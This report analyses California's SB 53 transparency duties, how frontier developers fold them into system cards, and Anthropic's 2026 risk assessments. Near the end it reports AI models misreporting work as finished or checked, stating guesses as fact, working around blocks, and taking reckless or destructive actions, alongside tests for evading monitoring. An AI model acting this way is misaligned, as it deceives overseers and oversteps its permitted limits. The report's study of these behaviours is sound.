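# California SB 53 transparency reports at model release and their merger with system cards

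## What California requires when a frontier model is released

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a law on the safety of the AI models that take the most computing power to train. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Among other things, it requires a company that releases such a model to publish a transparency report by the time of release. Every company's report must include basic facts about the model. The largest companies must also summarise how they assessed whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe, and what they found.

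Documents of this sort existed long before the law. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a developer's public account of what a model can do, how the developer tested it for dangerous abilities, and what safeguards apply to it. Until 2026 the leading developers published these cards voluntarily, with very mixed results.

### Voluntary cards before 2026

At an international summit in 2024, Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, pledging to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks and to disclose whether outside organisations had taken part in testing. In March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview" without a model card. A six-page card followed three weeks later (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology,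 a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests or had decided to hold back the results until the full release. Google replied that it had broken no commitment and that a fuller report would follow with the final version.

A longer report appeared in late June, but the complaint continued. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the AI laboratory Google DeepMind of a breach of trust, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google DeepMind answered that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. Among other requests, the lawmakers asked Google to define "deployment" as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. Without an agreed definition, the two sides could keep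 arguing about whether the card was late.

That spring, Meta's card for Llama 4 gave about as little detail as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1. OpenAI said the model was "not a frontier model", since the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks.

Broader surveys have also found gaps in disclosure. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of 100 model cards, found technical categories of information in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on much more than safety, the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues had already concluded in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that the industry had no settled norms for transparency. SB 53 drew heavily on that report,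 which Newsom had commissioned in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor.

### Which developers and models the law covers

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), so developers do not decide for themselves which models count as frontier. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. Both definitions are in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted bill in an archive of AI legislation, gives them in full.

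Computing power counts toward the threshold whether the developer uses it in the original training run or in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, so a model can pass the threshold after its first training run ends. How the model ranks against the developer's other models is irrelevant. OpenAI's reason for publishing nothing on GPT-4.1 would therefore not exempt that model, though it might still fall outside the law if it took less computing power than the threshold.

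Companies fall into two tiers:

- A **frontier developer** has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.
- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

Developers in both tiers must publish a transparency report only for frontier models. If a large frontier developer releases a model below the compute threshold, SB 53 does not require a report for it.

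The legislature expected the numerical thresholds to become outdated, so the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Among other factors, it must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model or company falls under them.

### Catastrophic risk and deployment

The risk part of the report concerns catastrophic risk only, and the statute defines that narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

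- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model outputs if a substantially similar version is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

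The condition about human oversight affects which cyberattacks the statutory definition covers. If a model attacks a power grid on its own and causes $2 billion in damage, the event fits the definition. If a criminal directs the same model through the same attack step by step, it probably does not, because a human was supervising. Developers may well test for assisted attacks anyway, and many security experts would want them to.

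"Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving someone access for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the model does not count, so a developer can let outside testers use a model without first publishing a report. SB 53 has no exception for previews. A developer could argue that a preview serves mainly to evaluate the model, but that would be hard to defend for a product open to the general public, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was.

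Using a model inside the company does not count as deployment. For internal use, a large frontier developer sends summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the public sees an account of a model's risks only once the model is released.

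### The seven basic facts

The duty to report sits in subdivision (c) of section 22757.12. In the codified text, as Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prints it, every frontier developer must "clearly and conspicuously" publish on its website:

1. the developer's internet website;
2. a mechanism that lets a natural person communicate with the developer;
3. the model's release date;
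4. the languages it supports;
5. the modalities of output it supports, such as text, images or audio;
6. its intended uses;
7. any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use.

Most of these items could appear on a product page, and none requires the developer to have run a safety test. The law requires nothing more at release from a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less.

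### The four risk summaries

A large frontier developer must add summaries of four further matters:

1. the assessments of catastrophic risk from the model that it conducted under its frontier AI framework;
2. the results of those assessments;
3. the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
4. other steps it took to fulfil the framework's requirements for this model.

The developer must publish the items on both lists before or when it deploys the model. A card published three weeks after the model, as Google's was, would be late. The developer may include the items in a larger document, such as a system card.

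The required contents of the summaries depend on the framework named in the first item. A frontier AI framework is the developer's own published set of protocols for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists ten subjects that the framework must address. These include the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it then applies, how it reviews both before deciding to deploy, and how it uses third parties. The law sets no threshold of its own and names no test that a model has to pass. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, states that the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks.

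Two companies can release equally capable models on the same day, report very different things, and both comply. If one company's framework calls for a trial of whether the model helps novices with laboratory work and the other's calls for a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge, each company only has to summarize its own assessment. Revising a framework also changes future reports. Kahn and Nolan reported that OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework's risk categories in April 2025. Persuasion probably falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but dropping a category that falls within it would change future reports in the same way.

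This freedom has some limits. The developer must publish its framework and comply with it. It must also review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. Readers can therefore compare a transparency report with the framework to see whether a promised assessment is missing. This comparison is the main tool the law gives outsiders, and its usefulness depends on how specific the framework is.

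### Redactions, false statements and penalties

A developer may redact what it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The section does not provide for any official to approve redactions beforehand.

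A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about its implementation of, or compliance with, its framework. Neither prohibition applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances, so sincere belief does not excuse an unreasonable claim.

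This good-faith exception covers only statements, and the duty to comply with the framework has no such exception. A company that skipped a promised test but honestly believed it had run it might avoid liability for reporting that the test was done, yet still be liable for skipping it.

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a compliant document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report a safety incident as required or breaks its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers are also legally required to publish the basic facts, but this law sets no civil penalty if they don't.

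### How the duty changed in drafting

The transparency report was added to SB 53 after the state Senate first passed the bill, by 37 votes to 0, on 28 May 2025. On 9 July its author, Senator Scott Wiener, announced the amendments that made it a transparency law, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The resulting version was considerably more demanding than the one Newsom signed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), for its hearing of 16 July, sets out that text, together with amendments that Wiener had accepted.

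| | July 2025 text, as amended | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | All frontier developers; risk summaries only above $500 million |
| Which models | Foundation models under the developer's safety protocol | Frontier models only |
| Risk content | Results and the reasoning behind them, thresholds reached, why the developer chose to deploy | Summaries of assessments, results and other framework steps |
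| Outside evaluators | Time and extent of access, independence, constraints on testing and disclosure | The extent of their involvement |
| Risks from internal use | Published assessments | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $10,000 to $10 million, by tier | $1 million |

Most of the narrowing came with amendments on 5 September. According to the committee's second analysis, the amendments responded to opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to tech industry lobbying. The Assembly passed the amended bill 45 to 7 on 12 September, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

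Under the July text, a company with enough computing power but less than $100 million in revenue did not have to publish a report; now it must report the seven basic facts. Companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million no longer have to report on risk. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to any revenue test, arguing that small companies can build dangerous models too, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They had some support from Bommasani and colleagues, who had cautioned against generic thresholds based on a developer's size.

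The enacted law also cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million but raised the maximum for minor violations. The July text reserved the $10 million penalty for a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. For an unknowing violation without that risk, such as a late report, it capped the penalty at $10,000 and gave a first offender 30 days to correct the violation. The enacted law has no such grace period and sets a single ceiling of $1 million. The same trade groups objected to a million-dollar fine for a possible paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. A fine of that size for a late report seems unlikely because the amount must depend on severity, but the text no longer rules it out.

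For readers of the reports, the lost detail about evaluators may matter more than any of this. A developer would have had to disclose how long outside testers had the model, whether the testers were independent, and whether the developer had restricted what they could tell the public or the government. A developer can meet the requirement to disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" with much less information.

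An earlier version of the bill would have gone further by requiring annual independent audits from 2030. An auditor with access to the developer's materials would have judged whether the developer had substantially complied with its safety protocol, identified any passage too vague to determine compliance, and then sent a high-level summary to the Attorney General within 30 days. In July, the committee argued for the audits by comparing self-assessment to students grading their own exams, and it chose 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The September amendments removed the requirement. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) notes that Newsom had signed separate bills on independent audits by mid-September 2026. The governor's office describes them as the nation's first standards for third-party audits of AI, according to CBS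 News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

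## Separate report or system card: the form developers chose

SB 53 requires a transparency report, but section 22757.12(c)(3) lets a developer publish the required items "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all released larger documents with their models in 2026, and none of them is known to have published a standalone SB 53 report.

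### What the larger-document clause does

Under this clause, a developer can put the required items in the system card it already planned to publish. The subdivision does not require the developer to mention SB 53 in the card or identify the passages that satisfy the law. Soon after Newsom signed the bill, the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) wrote that a developer may present the report as a system or model card. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), wrote that developers who already disclose the required information in their cards would comply.

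The clause doesn't waive any of the required items, though. It protects a developer that "publishes the information described in paragraph (1) or (2)". That developer "shall be deemed in compliance with the applicable paragraph", according to the text on Public.Law, so compliance with each paragraph is separate. Paragraph (1) covers seven basic facts and paragraph (2) covers the risk summaries. If a system card summarises every catastrophic-risk assessment but omits the languages the model supports, the developer has met paragraph (2) but not paragraph (1).

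The clause is less clear about the deadline. A developer that published its system card three weeks after release could argue that the clause deems it compliant with the whole paragraph, including the deadline. That argument would make the deadline meaningless for any developer that uses a system card, and a court would probably reject it.

The system card remains voluntary. A developer could instead publish a few pages with the eleven required items and still comply. Paragraph (4) encourages developers to match or exceed "industry best practices" in these disclosures but doesn't require it. So most of what developers put in their cards about a model's honesty, coding ability or personality goes beyond what the law requires.

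### Whether the items can sit in several documents

Developers usually spread information about a model across several places. The rules for users may be in a usage policy, the contact details on a help page and the test results in the system card. SB 53 does not mention links, so it is unclear whether a developer can comply this way.

Most of the wording favours a single document. Paragraph (1) requires "a transparency report containing all of the following", paragraph (2) requires large developers to include their summaries in that same report, and a further clause refers to "a larger document" in the singular. If developers could publish the items separately anywhere on their websites, the legislature would have had little reason to add a clause permitting a larger document. The developer must also publish the report "clearly and conspicuously", which is hard to reconcile with making readers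 find the parts on three unconnected pages.

The open reading has some support too. The duty exists to inform the public, and readers learn the same thing whether a system card links to the usage policy or reprints it in an appendix. The phrase "the applicable paragraph" also suggests that the basic facts could go in one larger document and the risk summaries in another.

A sensible middle position is to accept a clearly labelled link in the card for an item such as the restrictions on use, and to treat an item as missing if the card neither contains it nor links to it. A court might be stricter.

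Even if links are lawful, they have practical drawbacks. A company can rewrite its usage policy a week after a release without changing the card, and later readers then see the new rules instead of the ones that applied at release. Links can also lead to another model's card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the card of an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, under ten headings, including known limitations, safety policies and acceptable usage. That earlier card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), came out in November 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The card for a later model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, likewise refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for acceptable usage. Readers who follow these links find terms that Google wrote for a different model and have to assume that they apply unchanged.

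### What each developer published

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it wrote to satisfy the law. It noted that it already released detailed system cards with new models and that the law made "those types of transparency practices" mandatory. The announcement is most naturally read as treating the system card as the transparency report, though Anthropic did not say so outright. Anthropic also called for a federal law requiring developers to publish system cards at deployment and update them after substantial modifications. This would go further than SB 53, which requires certain information but not a system card.

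Google calls its release documents model cards, and the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro does not mention SB 53. The disclosure section of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers what Google would tell governments if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. It also allows for sharing information with other outside organisations. The framework does not mention a public report at release.

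A Google model card does not show whether SB 53 applies to the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists cards for music generators, robotics models and small language models alongside Gemini 4 Argon. Probably not all of these were trained with more than 10^26 operations.

In 2026 Meta began publishing long reports with its Muse Spark models. It called the first one the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. In July it titled the report for the next version the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. The July report's governance section refers to Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework but not to any law.

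When it introduced the format, Meta promised that the reports would cover its risk assessments and evaluation results, the rationale for its deployment decisions, and the limitations it was still working on. That is more than SB 53 requires. The July 2025 draft would have required developers to explain their deployment decisions, but the final law does not.

**xAI**, which makes the Grok models and now does business as SpaceXAI, has used both common names, "system card" and "model card". Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, describes itself as a model card in the introduction. By August the company had settled on "model card". According to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the document's main purpose is to detail what the model can do and where it is most useful. Safety results come after long chapters on coding, office work and engineering. SB 53's larger-document clause allows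 this because it sets no condition on the larger document's main purpose.

The Grok 4.6 card mentions xAI's framework but not SB 53, which xAI now refers to less often. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from late December, stated that it complied with SB 53 and reproduced the law's definition of catastrophic risk. In its public transparency section, it listed benchmark results at major releases among the things xAI "may publish". The version that took effect six months later, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI but does not mention SB 53. Its only reporting commitment is that xAI will document the results of its risk assessments, and it does not promise to publish them. Neither wording changes xAI's obligations under SB 53, but the current framework does not indicate that a public report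 is required.

**OpenAI.** OpenAI publishes a system card for each major model and addenda for related or updated ones. Its *Deployment safety* page, which collects these documents, lists no separate SB 53 report. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised details of its safety testing in the system card at launch. It then also published a separate safety overview, which shares some paragraphs with the system card.

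| Developer | Release document in 2026 | Reference to SB 53 | Standalone SB 53 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | System card, with a summary on its Transparency Hub | In the announcement of its compliance framework, which links system cards to the law | None found |
| OpenAI | System card or addendum | In its framework, which uses the law's term "transparency reports" | None found |
| Google | Model card | None in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card | None found |
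| Meta | Safety & Preparedness Report, then Evaluation Report | None in the governance section of the July report | None found |
| xAI | System card, later model card | None in the Grok 4.6 card or the current framework; present in the 2025 framework | None found |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Not established | Not established | Not established |

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares the safety policies of Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia with those of other companies. But a company can write a safety policy without training a model above the compute threshold. It is unclear whether any of the three released such a model in 2026. If none did, they owed no transparency report.

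### Which OpenAI document is the transparency report?

OpenAI's case is harder than the others because its *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026, describes the company's SB 53 report and its system cards as if they were different things. The document is both OpenAI's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the safety framework the company maintains under the EU code of practice.

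In Section 4, OpenAI says it documents the results of its risk assessments and mitigations for each model in scope in a "Safety and Security Model Report", which it equates with the "Transparency Reports" of the California law. It says it also publishes details of the assessments "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches".

The word "also" suggests that system cards are an additional place for these details, which would presumably make the Model Report a different document. SB 53 requires the transparency report to be public, yet OpenAI's Deployment safety page lists only cards and addenda. The page links to "transparency reports", but those are about data requests, content moderation and child safety.

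The term probably comes from Europe. "Safety and security model reports" is a heading in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document based mainly on the EU code. Europe and California ask for similar information, but as Davis Wright Tremaine noted, the EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose it directly to regulators, while California requires them to publish it on their websites. Within OpenAI's group, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU code.

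Perhaps the most likely explanation is that OpenAI writes its Model Reports for European regulators and relies on its system cards, through the larger-document clause, to comply with California's law. The parenthesis would then be a loose way of saying that both laws require similar content. If so, the system card itself must contain all eleven items, because a confidential report cannot satisfy a duty to publish. OpenAI may instead publish each Model Report somewhere less prominent than its system card page, though SB 53 requires a conspicuous place.

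Someone checking compliance who finds an item missing from a system card can't tell whether OpenAI left it out or put it in the other document. Section 4 also commits OpenAI to deciding every six months whether the Model Reports for its most capable models need updating. If those reports are not public, outsiders will see the changes only when OpenAI also revises a system card. A sentence in each system card identifying it as the SB 53 transparency report would remove the ambiguity.

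### Anthropic's Transparency Hub

In addition to its system cards, Anthropic publishes a shorter summary of each Claude model on the Model Report page of its *Transparency Hub* (2026), dated 2 October. Each summary has a table with the model's description, release month, input and output types, and notes on training data. It also links to the usage policy and the full system card. Below the table, Anthropic summarises selected safety tests in plain language, often citing the section of the system card that gives the details.

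The selection varies by model. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic chose tests of political even-handedness and honesty. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it chose election integrity and the model's resistance to misuse when acting as an agent. Readers would have to open the system cards to compare the two models on honesty. Both entries end with a section on catastrophic risks, covering chemical and biological weapons, autonomous AI research and the chance that the model acts in ways Anthropic did not intend.

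Paragraph (2) of the law requires "summaries", which arguably describes a page like this better than a very long system card. But Anthropic does not present the page as an SB 53 document. The page's section on catastrophic risks is headed "RSP Evaluations", after the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as its voluntary safety policy. SB 53 requires assessments conducted under the developer's frontier AI framework, which for Anthropic is the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic says this framework grew out of practices it had followed for years under the voluntary policy, so the same tests may well serve both, but readers of the page have to infer this.

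Developers also use similar names for different kinds of documents. Anthropic's "Model Report" is a public web page that condenses a system card, while OpenAI's "Safety and Security Model Report" seems to be a separate document that may not be public.

### The seven basic facts in four releases

The basic facts take almost no effort to provide, so they are a good test of whether developers checked their release documents against the statute. The table below covers four releases from 2026. The Claude column covers the Transparency Hub entry, which is a summary, so an item missing there may still appear in the system card. The Muse Spark 1.1 report is more than 100 pages long, and the table shows only what Meta put in the introduction or a dedicated section.

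| Basic fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro model card | Grok 4.6 model card | Muse Spark 1.1 report | Claude Sonnet 5.5 Hub entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Linked | Linked | Linked | The entry is on it |
| Contact mechanism | None | None | One author's e-mail address | None |
| Release date | Month of the card | Day, on the cover | Day, on the first page | Month |
| Languages | None listed | None listed as supported | No section | None listed |
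| Output modalities | Text | Text | No section | Text and diagrams |
| Intended uses | Agents, coding, long or mixed-media input, algorithms | Coding, engineering, office work, research | Meta AI and outside developers' applications | Everyday tasks, bug fixes, office documents |
| Restrictions on use | Earlier model's card and linked terms | Linked policy and terms, with a warning about high-stakes decisions | Content safety policy | Linked usage policy |

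The comparison assumes that SB 53 covers these models. Outsiders can't confirm this from the Gemini and Grok cards, which don't state how much computing power the developers used in training. The assumption seems fair for both, since Google DeepMind described Gemini 3.1 Pro as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks and xAI called Grok 4.6 its most capable model to date.

The disclosures are weakest on supported languages. Google reports a safety evaluation "across multiple languages" but names none of them. xAI names the six languages in which it tested whether Grok 4.6 refuses harmful requests (English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian). That list doesn't show which languages the model supports, and Grok can presumably hold a conversation in many more.

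Developers have some excuse for not listing supported languages, because a language model learns some languages well and others badly, and section 22757.12 doesn't define "supported." But a developer can choose its own definition and publish the list. The list would also help readers judge safety testing. If xAI listed Hindi, for example, readers could see that its refusal test did not cover one of its supported languages.

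Neither the Gemini card nor the Grok card includes the contact mechanism. However, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a document for the European market that also covers Grok 4.6, lists a postal address in Palo Alto and a representative in Tallinn. Its last update was on 12 August, the date of the Grok 4.6 card. A postal address does enable a person to communicate with the company, but the card does not link to the summary, so the address counts as a contact mechanism only on the most generous version of the open reading.

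Meta did better, possibly by accident. Its report is laid out like a research paper, which usually includes an address for correspondence, and Meta gave one named author's work e-mail. That meets the wording of the law, but only as long as the author stays at Meta.

Giving only the month of release is a small shortfall, but a reader needs the exact day to check whether the report came out on time. Google's index of model cards lists 19 February 2026 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that is the date of the card's last update, and Google may have published the first version earlier. xAI handles this better by including a changelog in its card. The changelog shows that the company revised the document on 17 August, five days after the date on the cover, and corrected several results, including those of a test that measures how often the model complies with harmful cybersecurity requests.

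xAI also gives the fullest account of restrictions. Besides linking to its acceptable use policy, it warns that Grok 4.6 is not intended for autonomous high-stakes decisions in fields such as medicine, law and finance without human oversight and expert checks.

On the strict reading, the Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6 cards both fail to meet paragraph (1). On the open reading, Google is in a stronger position because its card links to documentation for the products that offer the model, where a list of languages or a contact form could fill the gaps. xAI would need a language list somewhere on its website. These omissions are minor, and the Attorney General seems unlikely to sue over them alone, but they suggest that the companies kept their existing templates without checking them against each item in the statute.

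### Smaller developers and open-weight models

A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less needs to report only the seven basic facts, which could fit into one paragraph. A hypothetical company might give its web address and an e-mail address for questions, then state that it released its model on 3 March 2026, that the model writes text in English and Spanish, that it is meant for software development, and that the licence forbids use in weapons.

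It is difficult to name a real company in this position because an outsider would have to know how much computing power the developer had used and how much it had earned. A published safety policy does not show either. METR lists Magic and Cohere, both far smaller than Google, among the companies with such policies, but having one does not make a company a frontier developer under SB 53.

In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed.

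SB 53 gives no special treatment to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Posting a frontier model's weights counts as deployment, so the developer must publish a report by the day it posts them, with the same contents required for a closed model. Google's index includes a card for Gemma 4, one of its open-weight models. SB 53 requires a report on Gemma 4 only if training it took more than 10^26 operations, in which case Google must include the risk summaries as well as the basic facts.

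Many open-weight developers post their weights and model cards on a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, but SB 53 requires developers to publish the report on their own websites. A card that exists only on the platform would probably not satisfy the law, even if it contained all seven required facts.

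## Anthropic's published risk assessments

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release of its Claude models. The 2026 cards mostly assess catastrophic risk in the same way. Anthropic defines levels of dangerous ability in advance, tests the model, decides whether to treat it as having reached each level, and applies matching safeguards. The fullest example is the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June. It has more than 300 pages, including a little over 50 on catastrophic risk and cyberattacks.

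The June card also includes some basic facts that Anthropic leaves out of its shorter web summaries. It links to a support page for contacting the company and lists text as the only output. The card's only information about languages is that Claude is multilingual and that quality varies, so Anthropic does little better on this item than Google or xAI.

### The levels of danger

Anthropic uses these levels in the June card:

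- **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them.
- **CB-2:** the model can stand in for the rare experts whose knowledge is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.
- **Autonomy threat model 1:** people rely heavily on the model and give it access to sensitive systems, and it is capable enough of acting alone and covertly that its misbehaviour could plausibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe.
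- **Autonomy threat model 2:** the model can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, including AI itself.
- **Cyber Tiers 1 and 2:** in Tier 1 the model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still needs people to complete large operations. In Tier 2 it runs whole operations by itself and develops new methods.

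Most of these threat models fit SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but autonomy threat model 2, which concerns faster AI research, does not. Faster research is not in itself an incident that kills people or destroys property, so Anthropic's long discussion of it probably goes beyond what the law requires.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the tests that models outgrew

The first card of the year, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, came out in February. Anthropic tested the model's safeguards, honesty, behavior as an agent and effect on users' wellbeing, and broadly assessed its alignment. Anthropic says it has deployed its filters against chemical and biological misuse with all its recent frontier models, which would include Opus 4.6.

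Anthropic used a set of automated tasks to judge whether Opus 4.6 could speed up AI research. A model that failed them probably lacked the necessary skills, but passing did not prove that a model had them. In one task, Opus 4.6 made a small language model train about 30 times faster. Anthropic equated any speed-up above fourfold with four to eight hours of human effort.

By June, Anthropic could no longer use the tasks to rule anything out, because Mythos 5 beat the thresholds for top human performance on all but one of them. Anthropic now reports the scores only for comparison with earlier models.

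Anthropic also found that it had run the training task on machines with different processors, so the measured speed-up depended partly on which machine a model got. When Anthropic repeated the test on fixed hardware, Opus 4.6's result barely changed, but the figure for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, rose from about 42 times to 61. Anthropic also disclosed that it had printed 16.53 instead of 22.33 in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It deserves credit for publishing these corrections, but they are a good reason to treat any single benchmark figure in a card as rough.

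### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5 is available to the public, with filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant filters lifted, and at launch Anthropic gave it only to a small number of vetted partners. Most of the risk tests used Mythos 5, or a version without the usual training against harmful answers, so the results would reflect what the underlying model can do.

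**Known weapons.** Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as CB-1, though it says it can't be fully confident that any model passes that threshold. On virology questions that include images, the model scored 0.56, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two longer virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. Anthropic based the classification more on precaution than on these scores. It had been unable to rule out CB-1 for weaker models, so it would have needed compelling evidence to classify this one lower. The safeguards for CB-1 include filters that block help with these weapons in real time, a bug bounty for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic rates the remaining risk as low but not negligible.

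The decision on new weapons was much closer. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of the CB-2 threshold but is close to it. The strongest evidence that it crosses the threshold came from a crop-protection exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the pairs with a general microbiologist beat all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

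However, expert testers found that the model rarely came up with new ideas and often carried out flawed plans after noticing the flaws. In a separate trial, five teams used it to develop a catastrophic scenario, and every plan had critical gaps.

Six pairs are too few to show how far the model closes the gap between generalists and specialists, and Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. The CB-2 decision therefore depends heavily on judgement, and a reasonable person could reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. Anthropic itself thinks the model could materially improve the chances of a well-resourced expert team.

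Anthropic found that Fable 5 had not crossed the threshold, but still gave it a second layer of filters that restrict advanced biology research. In the consumer apps, the system passes flagged requests to an older Opus model. Anthropic admitted that it had favoured broad coverage over precision to launch sooner. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by early August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. This may have reduced safety only slightly if most of the blocked requests were harmless. However, when Anthropic assessed the remaining risk for the June card, the wider filters were still in place.

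A model crosses Anthropic's AI research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress, which Anthropic takes to mean a sustained doubling of its pace. Anthropic relies mainly on its staff's experience as evidence that the model could not replace them. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, Anthropic found 41 cases where the model stated an unverified guess as fact, 16 where it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't, and nine where it worked around a block instead of stopping.

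Anthropic assesses acceleration using a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Mythos 5 scored 161.29, against 158.91 for the best version of Mythos Preview. Both scores are above the earlier trend by a similar amount, which Anthropic interprets as a single jump with no further acceleration. Anthropic also measures how much AI speeds up its own research, but it keeps most of those measures private for competitive reasons. Outsiders can therefore examine the index and the mistakes Anthropic chose to publish, but they can't check the rest.

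**Alignment risk** is the risk of serious harm from a model acting in ways Anthropic did not intend. Anthropic rated it very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task, but Anthropic saw no sign of unexpected, coherent goals, and tests suggested that the model was no better than earlier models at evading monitoring. The executive summary overstated Anthropic's estimate as "low" for about two weeks, until Anthropic corrected it on 25 June to match the body of the card.

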